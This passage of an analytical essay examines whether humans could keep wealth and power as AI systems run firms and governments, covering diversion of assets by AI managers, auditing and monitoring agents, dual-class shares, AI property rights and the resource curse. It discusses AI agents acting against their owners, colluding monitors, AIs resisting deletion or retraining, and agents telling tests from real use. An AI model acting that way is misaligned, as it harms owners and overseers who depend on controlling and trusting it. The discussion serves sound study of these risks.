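| Nothing | 2,600-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% of their wealth | 2,500-fold | 92% | 71% |
| 1% of their wealth | 1,700-fold | 47% | 12% |

The last row fits both views. Hanson would point out that people are 1,700 times richer and that the machines took only a twentieth of each year's return, while Christiano would point out that people no longer own most of the world. Whether that counts as a loss of power is a separate dispute.

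A diversion of 1% is not extreme compared with the estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of share value a year in a country with strong courts. But when human managers cheat their shareholders, they spend the money, divide it in divorces and leave it to their children, so the wealth stays in human hands. Machines in the example could end up with more than the owners because they spend nothing and keep what they take. If the owners also spent nothing, they would still hold about 66% after 50 years.

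The example leaves out detection. If inspectors found all the diverted assets every ten years and returned them to their owners, the machines would never hold more than about 9% of the total. Beren's argument about losing a slice of each investment round also works only if nobody ever takes the slices back. The machines would also need a way to hold the assets, which depends on property law.

### Paying and auditing a machine

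Some of the usual ways of controlling managers would not work on machines. Boards pay executives in shares because executives want money. Kolt points out that an AI agent pursues whatever its training has made it pursue, which may not include money. A developer could make an agent want wealth so that pay would motivate it, but this would create the conflict of interest that paying managers in shares is meant to reduce.

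A machine that wants nothing for itself has no motive to divert 1% a year, which is partly good news for shareholders. Kolt thinks the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar case and gives wrong information about company policy. Such mistakes would cost owners money even though the machine gains nothing. Still, AI agents have already acted against the wishes of the people they worked for, so owners can't assume that incompetence is the only danger.

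Audits and shareholder meetings would also become harder. An auditor can check a sample of a firm's payments, but machines may make far more decisions than any person could read. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a business decision was a good one. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on why it is circular to ask humans to monitor systems that firms bought because they outperform humans.

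Owners could use other machines to monitor the ones running the firm, which Kolt considers promising but risky. The monitors could fail in the same ways as the systems they watch, and people who trusted them would be less likely to check for themselves. AI agents can also delegate parts of a job to other agents, which puts more steps between the owner and the agent that did the work, and some of these agents might collude.

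The threat of a takeover could weaken for a similar reason. Bad managers fear a takeover because the new owner would bring in different managers. If most large firms relied on the same two or three AI systems, a new owner might replace the machine managers with near-copies. Competition between several independent developers would help shareholders here, even if it pushed firms to replace their staff faster.

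Before letting a machine handle real money, owners could copy it and put the copy through thousands of invented situations in which it could steal, which no board can do with a human chief executive. This works only if the machine can't tell the tests from real business.

### Advisers who tell owners the truth

Owners might not have to do this checking themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects people to have AI advisers that serve them faithfully, if developers can solve alignment. Before a vote on whether to let machines choose the board, for example, a shareholder could ask her adviser whether the change would eventually leave her powerless, and vote against it if so. Davidson makes much the same argument about political leaders and the heads of AI companies.

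The argument assumes only that each shareholder wants to keep her own power and is willing to ask for advice. Shareholders wouldn't have to cooperate or care about humanity. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people wouldn't ask for advice before the organisations they run had deceived them. He accepts that many other people could lose out, and that some owners might use their advisers to seize power from everyone else.

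Another participant in the debate objected that careful owners would lose to reckless ones. Suppose two firms compete and only the stronger survives. Firm A orders its machines to make the firm as powerful as possible. Firm B gives the same order but insists that its human owners stay in charge. The objector expected firm A to win, leaving no humans in control.

Greenblatt's reply depended on whether alignment was solved. If it was, firm B's machines could do everything firm A's did and still let the owners decide how to use the proceeds, and keeping the owners alive and in charge would cost almost nothing.

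If alignment wasn't solved, firm B would have to stop for, say, a month to work on it. Suppose firm B is equally likely to have started anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead. After losing a month, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If the month's work has an even chance of success, firm B has a one-in-six chance of both winning and keeping its owners in control, compared with one in two if it had needed no delay.

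Greenblatt regarded that as a serious setback, but one that firm B would suffer only once. The objector thought that making machines safe, and proving them safe, would continue to take more effort than skipping the work. A firm that had to stop for a month before each new generation of machines would soon fall behind. Nobody yet knows whether the setback would recur, and the argument that shareholders can be confident depends heavily on the answer.

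Kulveit doubts that personal AI advisers would be enough, even if they were perfectly loyal. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he points out that firms and governments would have AI systems too, and could afford better ones. He gives the example of suing a very large company. The company can hire better lawyers today, but they are still human, so a clever plaintiff has some chance of outwitting them. He would expect the plaintiff's cheap AI to lose to the most powerful system money could buy.

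He adds that a company depends on thousands of people who forget things, misunderstand one another and have their own careers to think about. Machines would remove most of these problems. A company's AI systems could share information and follow one plan, while citizens' AI advisers would serve people with different aims. Large organisations would therefore gain more from AI than individuals would, and people's share of influence could shrink even though each of them had a better adviser than any king ever had.

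Kulveit's reply is convincing about customers, workers and citizens who have to deal with a powerful firm, but less so about shareholders, because the firm's machines should be working for them. One of his readers asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders, and the essay contains no answer. Kulveit has argued elsewhere that even chief executives often serve the needs of their organisation more than they direct it, and that machines would serve the organisation too. That would ruin shareholders only if the organisation's aims drifted a long way from profit and neither the owners nor their advisers objected.

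Small shareholders are in a weaker position than large ones. The teacher's cheap adviser might not understand what a huge company's systems were doing any better than she does. Another reader thought that personal advisers with similar values could coordinate far better than people do. A pension fund could also pay for a much better adviser on behalf of a million teachers, but the teacher would then depend on the fund, whose managers might also be machines.

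Kulveit admits he is guessing about how such contests would go. No good theory explains how a gap in reasoning ability affects the bargains two sides reach. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems of different strengths negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He still thinks loyal advisers would help a little, though he would rely more on a state whose purpose was to keep its citizens powerful.

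### Shares in the profits without a say

A warning helps owners only if they can act on it. An ordinary share combines cash-flow rights (a claim to part of the firm's profits) with control rights (a say over what the firm does). A company can sell cash-flow rights without control rights, as the AI company Anthropic did on a very large scale when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five kinds of share in Anthropic's October filing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds details about the employees' class.

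| Class | Main holders | Claim to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than founders | No | On a few matters |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Almost none |
| T (one share) | A trust with five seats for trustees | No | Elects most of the board |

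The founders' share and the trust's share carry most of the power but no right to profits. The founders' share decides almost everything that shareholders vote on, except for the directors whom the trust chooses. If most of the founders can't agree, it is voted the way the public voted. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, and the trust's share has no end date. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can elect and remove the directors who make up most of the board.

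The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's stake at about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, or roughly 22% for all seven. These shares bring their combined vote to about 61%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they gave away 80% of their present holdings, they would keep about 4.5% of Class A and still cast more than half of the votes.

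Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it also warned them that the structure makes it harder to remove directors or carry out an unwelcome takeover, and that the founders and the trust may have different interests from other shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a further warning that some decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term.

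The reason given for all this is safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance profit against a wider purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as promising to take as long as necessary over training and releasing AI systems, whatever the business pressure. Shareholders who could replace the board might not allow that. Weak shareholders could therefore make it easier for a company to keep its machines under human control, as long as the people who hold the votes use them for that purpose.

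Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price rose by more than a third on the first day, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Evidently, many investors will pay for a share of the profits without a say in how the company is run, at least when they expect the profits to be enormous.

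Anthropic's design is new, but it is becoming common for companies to separate votes from profits. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

The evidence on whether having several classes of share harms shareholders is mixed. Ritter found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But *Misalignment Under the Radar* reports that companies with both several classes of share and a classified board, on which only some directors come up for election each year, did worse than the market. Ritter's result may partly reflect bargaining power, since investors will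 let founders keep the votes if the company is very promising. Neither finding shows how the same company would have done under different rules.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so that outsiders can't replace them all in one year. Stock exchange rules already exempt the company from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, because the trust controls most board seats. Its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

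People hold all the power in this arrangement, so it is not an example of machines taking control, but the outside shareholders have lost most of the protections the retired teacher has. They can still sue or sell their shares. However, a low share price wouldn't let a bidder buy control, because the deciding votes are not for sale on the market. If the founders and trustees came to rely on machines to run the company and failed to notice that something had gone wrong, an outside shareholder with an excellent adviser might see the problem years earlier and still be unable to replace any director.

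## Would the law go on protecting owners who do no work?

A shareholder who can't replace even one director still owns her shares. If the managers gave her shares to somebody else, she could sue, and a court would make the managers return them. Her ownership is worth something because judges, police officers and registry clerks uphold it. People who lived entirely on what they owned would need this protection to continue after their work had lost its value, and perhaps after machines had taken over the courts and the police.

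### Why workers don't rob retirees

Retired people already depend on the law to protect what they own. Many have considerable property and do no paid work, and younger adults could easily overpower them. Hanson argued that fear of punishment and of later seizures protects them, and could restrain machines too. His Quillette essay adds that even very powerful organisations usually want broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards before they move against anyone. A coalition strong enough to rob everybody else this year might break up the next.

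But workers also have reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves, they have parents, and retirees vote. A machine will never become human, so the comparison holds only if machines would fear for their own property when they saw people losing theirs.

### Would machines fear being next?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that machines would have this fear if they owned property. He means AI systems with lasting aims, which could turn down work, earn wages and buy shares or land. People would no longer own those systems, but they could still own chip factories, land and the companies that train AI.

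Assadi's main example is Alaska. Leaving out federal property, everything in the state is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. He thinks they hold back mainly because people in Ohio or Texas would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

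He also points to Russia, where between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war just after a world war, so these measures can't account for the whole collapse. But Lenin found the results bad enough to retreat from the policy within a few years.

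Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that any of this would protect people who produced nothing. Machines could agree to take property only from the useless, so a machine that was still working would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that better machines will eventually make today's machines useless too. A machine with savings would then be in the position of a retired human, and would not want a rule that took everything from those who stop working. Filan thought machines might keep up through upgrades instead, because engineers can inspect and alter a program far more easily than a brain.

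Machines could also agree to rob only humans, which wouldn't threaten obsolete machines. Assadi considers this unlikely if many kinds of AI have worked alongside people for years, since the world could then divide into rival groups in many other ways. He notes that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't steal his ice cream. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to police whom neither controls.

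Conquered people have often done worse. In the 1830s the American government removed the Cherokees from land it had recognised by treaty as theirs. Assadi argues that this did Americans a lot of harm, because other tribes then had less reason to trust their offers. But it didn't make white farmers doubt their own titles. This is strong evidence against his argument, because a society took one group's land without making most of its citizens feel less secure in theirs.

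His argument also fails if one machine can defeat everybody, or if machines coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules among themselves. He thinks both are unlikely. He puts the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5% to 10%, and he expects machines to have some of the same trouble making deals that people have, because they may hide what they can do and can't easily guarantee that they will keep their promises.

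Assadi hopes that paying wages to machines would also encourage safer AI, since a company could recover its training costs only from machines that wanted to repay them. But if companies became good at training such machines, the machines would hand over most of their wages and have little property to lose, which partly undermines his main argument.

### A peace based on trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also want machines to hold property, but they expect trade with people to prevent conflict. They start from present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the system's aims overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the first system. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to resist, and threatening to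 punish it won't deter it because it already expects the worst.

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means trying to disable the other side permanently, so shutting down an AI counts as one. The payoffs below are in invented units of value.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
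| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking gives humans more either way, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises from the model's assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend and that a war between two attackers destroys more than an attack by one side.

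A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted probably wouldn't solve it either. Honouring that right would burden people, so the AIs would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

Salib and Goldstein rely instead on small trades that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5, and the seller gets nothing. Sellers know this, so nobody trades and each side stays at 1. If courts make cheats pay compensation, each side gets 2 from a trade with cheating and 3 from an honest one.

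Each trade gains a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack would end the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than an attack would yield. A side that expects to be attacked, however, still does better by attacking, so the law would also have to give each side reason to expect peace from the other.

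The figure of 1,667 leaves out impatience. If a player values gains 5% less for each year it has to wait, an endless income of 250 a year is worth 5,000 today. That player would need at least 84 trades a year to prefer peace, even if the trading went on forever.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But everyone in these studies could still do useful work.

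Owners who do no work are much harder to protect in this way, because a machine could drive out a landlord and keep the land, but would lose an electrician's work by killing the electrician. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands, and that their scheme fails if human work becomes worthless to machines. They think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time if machines are short of something people don't need, such as specialised chips. But if machines are short of energy, they would have a reason to seize the power stations and let people starve.

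### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren argues that owners can lose their position even if nobody attacks them. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, landowning aristocrats held nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, even in countries that avoided violent revolution.

His explanation starts with rent. Farm yields were fairly predictable, so a landlord could charge a tenant nearly everything the farm produced beyond the tenant's needs. Factories made this much harder. Suppose a field earned £10 a year in rent and a mill built on it would earn £500. A landlord who knew only farming might be satisfied with £20. Even if the landlord guessed the mill's value, the mill owner could go to another landlord. Mill owners therefore kept most of the gain and used it to build more mills, often with little outside money.

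British history supports the outcome but complicates the explanation. Many aristocrats profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and other landowners collected payments for coal or rents from growing cities. In the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills, many of Britain's largest fortunes were still in land. English tenant farmers also owned livestock and equipment, and some grew rich, so landlords never took quite as much as Beren suggests.

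Landowners' position worsened sharply after railways and steamships began bringing in cheap North American grain, which reduced farm rents. Parliament had repealed the main tariffs on imported grain in 1846, when landowners still held most of its seats. In 1894 it introduced a new tax on inherited estates, and by 1919 the top rate was 40%. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. In Ireland, the government lent tenants money to buy out their landlords.

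British courts kept upholding landowners' titles to their land, even as the land brought in less money and influence. In France after 1789 and Russia after 1917, revolutionary governments seized land from nobles. So the law can protect owners for a very long time without preserving their place in society, and a new government can end that protection.

The comparison with machines is weakest on politics. British landowners faced a growing electorate that could tax them, and by 1918 nearly all men could vote. Machines can't vote, so they couldn't tax human owners unless they gained political influence some other way. Beren expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks the whole change could take decades or centuries. But he also notes that countries where aristocrats kept control tend to be poor today. A government that protected human owners by holding back machine-run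 industry might similarly fall behind its rivals.

### Priced out within the law

Some economists expect human property to become safer than ever. Trammell and Patel consider a future in which AI makes the world stable enough to end the shocks that used to wipe out fortunes, so families keep their wealth indefinitely.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that others assume, without argument, that humans will keep owning the capital. If AI systems can own assets, he expects them to end up with all the capital, because the systems that pursue the best returns will get them. If they can't, he thinks they will struggle to do business and the property system may stop working well. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human legal claims over superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

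Letting machines own property would lead to their owning everything only if they reinvested more of their income than people do, or earned more on it, and only if governments let the gap grow. Mowshowitz expects that if people weren't losing their wealth fast enough, machines might take it while still respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups that were rich but had little power.

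Salib and Goldstein mention a case that fits both his view and Assadi's. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they couldn't recover a loan if the borrower went to prison. The seizures therefore harmed other people's business, as Assadi would predict, but the Inquisition lasted for nearly three centuries.

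People could also become poorer without having their property seized. Mowshowitz notes that the economist Tyler Cowen's ideas for funding redistribution, such as taxing healthcare spending and homes in good locations, would tax people but not machines. A general consumption tax could do the same. Suppose a retired couple and a machine-run company each own $1 million and earn 5% a year. The couple spend all $50,000 of their income each year, including $10,000 in consumption tax. The company reinvests everything and pays no tax. After 30 years, the couple still have $1 million and the company has $4.3 million. If companies like this one have made land and electricity four times as expensive, the couple's $40,000 after tax buys only as much of them as $10,000 did at the start.

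Sensible rules could have a similar effect. An electricity supplier might offer a low price to any customer able to cut its demand within a second, which a data centre could do but a family cooking dinner couldn't. Lawmakers could prevent much of this by reserving a basic supply for households, or by taxing machine-run companies on their assets, if they noticed the problem and wanted to solve it.

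### How a machine could come to own property

An AI system can't own a bank account today, but a company can, and a machine could control the company. Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies have more flexible rules, and many states don't require them to disclose their owners. Some legal scholars argue that software could already control such a company. A person could set it up with a founding agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Whether courts would accept a company with no human members is disputed.

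A trust might also work. In a trust, one person holds property and must use it for a purpose or for somebody else's benefit. American law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care, although the pet owns nothing. A similar trust might pay for a program's computing time, with a human trustee who followed the program's advice.

The most direct route would be legal personhood, under which an AI system could hold rights and duties of its own. This need not include a vote, since American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which can't vote in American elections. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They oppose rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, partly because a program can copy itself easily. They would also consider withdrawing property rights from systems that used their wealth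 to become more dangerous to people.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a compromise called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The owners would have to identify themselves publicly and give an AI manager a digital certificate. Without the certificate, nothing the manager did would count as the company's act. The manager could then give other systems narrower permissions, for example to spend up to $500 on computing.

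The proposal is meant to help courts work out who is responsible when AI systems copy themselves, merge and disappear. A court could trace an action to the A-corp's owners, or take damages from assets that its AI manager needs. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving ones that pursue consistent goals, but they expect those goals to match the AI managers' own. An owner might therefore want profits paid out when the manager wanted to keep the money in the company, and proof of ownership on a public register wouldn't make the manager pay her.

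Some American states want to rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. In late June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The article argues that these laws settle the question too early and permanently. However, a later legislature could repeal them.

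Denying personhood doesn't necessarily stop machines from controlling property. Fox News reports that Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A company could presumably still own assets that an AI managed. Missouri's bill would go further and bar AI from owning property or holding corporate roles.

A similar bill in Ohio would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or marrying, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) defines AI broadly enough to cover almost any software that learns or solves problems. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to hold people responsible instead of "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

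Such a law would probably prevent an openly machine-run A-corp in Ohio. It would do less to stop a company whose human director approved everything the software recommended. Companies might also register elsewhere, since American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it is registered.

### The conditions for lasting ownership

Assadi's case for durable property requires many machines with different abilities, none able to win alone. They would have to arrive gradually enough to build savings under human law, and they would have to see an attack on human property as a threat to their own. The Cherokees' experience makes that last condition doubtful. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if people keep offering something that machines can't get without paying for it, and it would not help someone who merely owns land. Both proposals also require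 machines to own property, so the bills in Ohio and Missouri would block them.

The arguments that people would lose their property also depend on certain conditions. Mowshowitz's argument holds only if machines own assets, or control companies so fully that human ownership means little. Beren's holds only if people miss out on the new kinds of capital and governments let the resulting gap keep growing. Banning machine ownership would make both outcomes less likely if courts could tell when a human director was only a front for a machine.

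If machines reliably obeyed the law, they wouldn't rob owners, but owners would still depend on whoever made the law. The half of Americans who own almost no shares would have good reason to want the law changed.

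## Would governments serve people whose work they no longer need?

People without shares might still vote for a government that taxed the owners of machines and distributed the money. That would help them only if governments kept doing what voters wanted after they no longer needed voters' work.

### What states have needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that states serve people because they need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made rulers more responsive. A king who wanted to fight a longer war had to raise more tax, and the people who paid it demanded a say in return. Even collecting taxes takes cooperation, because no state has enough inspectors to force everybody to pay.

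Machines could change where the money comes from. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, give a formula by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on work, as a share of the economy's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how far taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, taxes on work can raise at most 0.6/1.3, or about 46% of output. If the labour share falls to 10%, the maximum is 0.1/1.05, or less than 10% of output. Governments in rich countries typically spend around 40% of output, so they would then have to raise most of their money elsewhere, presumably from firms that run on machines.

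Machines could also replace officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* says this would appeal to governments because software applies rules consistently, cannot be bribed and does not build a rival centre of power. Citizens might like it too, because services could be faster and less corrupt. But they would lose officials who make exceptions, such as accepting a late form because the applicant was in hospital. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

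### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Oil takes a lot of capital to extract, a few organisations control it, and its revenue can fund a government without much help from the population. States that live mainly on such income, instead of taxes on their people's work, are called rentier states. Many have served their citizens poorly, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

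Like Kulveit and his colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments to invest less in people who no longer bring in taxes. In their example, a government that no longer gained from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents always preferred human teachers.

They think the resource curse would be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler eventually wants other industries and the skilled people to work in them, but AI would keep improving. Oil states also need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, jobs that AI could do. And governments compete, so one that spent its AI revenue on its citizens might fall behind one that spent it on data centres.

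Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of a state's revenue that comes from companies as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But this share is a poor indicator of how a government treats people, since Norwegians are among the best-served citizens in the world.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which the state might also be short of money. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers, and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the government collects tax at each step. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell very little, so there would be few transactions to tax.

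Such a family would also have little reason to care whether anyone else was healthy or educated. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Carvalho thinks elites who needed nobody would undo public schooling, pensions and unemployment insurance, and see no reason to support a universal basic income.

He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. One step looks doubtful, because a government could still tax the family's factory and land, which are hard to hide, unless the family was already strong enough to refuse. In that case, the state's poverty would be as much a result of the elite's power as a cause of it.

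### How oil states treat their people

Irwin and his colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments depend on oil revenue. A comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, shows that this is wrong about Oman. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor around 1970, came under long-lasting autocrats in the 1970s, and later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

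Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Autocrats in most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it reassuring, because a ruler who provides welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat has passed.

The Gulf states also show that governments do not always look after people whose work they need. Their rulers have treated citizens, whose loyalty they needed, better than the foreign workers their economies depend on. In Qatar, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private firms. The state gives citizens free healthcare, help with housing and comfortable government jobs. Foreign workers have few rights and no vote, and employers can replace them with others from abroad.

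### Does oil hinder democracy?

Welfare can depend on one ruler's choices, so political scientists have also asked whether oil affects the kind of government a country has. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. He allowed for other likely influences, including income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

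Ross found that oil made countries less democratic. He estimated that oil lowered a country's democracy score by 1.5 points where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, as in Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the idea that governments respond to people they need, since farming employs many more people than mining for the same value of exports.

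The evidence on why this happened is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and firms were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. This result is the closest to Drago and Laine's argument, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for about 6%. Ross described these results as suggestive.

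Oil also did less harm in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people with no oil exports discovers a field that earns $10 billion a year. Ross's model predicts a fall of 0.93 points if average income was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He found no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Comparing countries with one another is risky, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Comparing each country with itself over time is safer, because it removes the influence of anything in the country that stays the same. Ross tried a version of this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

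Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed that weakness in 2011 with data from 1800 to 2006. They looked for countries that became less democratic as their income from resources grew. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight fitted the pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear relationship. Using a statistical model of 163 countries, they also found no sign that resource income harmed democracy, and some signs that it helped. They concluded that resource wealth does not make countries authoritarian.

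Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data and models. They argued that a curse could not have shown up in most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

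Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil on democracy to change around 1980. They found no strong harmful effect before that date and a marked one afterwards. After 1980, countries without much oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that many oil countries became more democratic, but had not compared them with countries without oil, which changed much more.

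The reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect, although Ross was defending his own earlier finding. The size of the effect is much less certain. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Oil explained only about 3% of the changes in democracy among oil producers after 1984.

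Andersen and Ross also cite studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, likewise found that resource windfalls did not change the political system in democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have even been more democratic on average than their neighbours. So oil money seems to help rulers who have never had to answer to voters, but there is little sign that it lets elected governments stop answering to them.

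### Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than 60 years before it found oil. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote, says it also had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Norwegians saved much of the oil income in a public fund, which by early 2025 was worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

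Still, the Norwegian government has never stopped needing its people. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on work, and Norwegians serve in its army. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall, but not that they would survive if the government no longer needed anyone's work.

Alaska relied on oil more heavily, and in some years oil has supplied more than four-fifths of the money the state government can spend freely. Alaska became a state in 1959, nine years before the discovery of the Prudhoe Bay oil field, so its voters already had elections, courts and the protection of the US Constitution. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's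 earnings.

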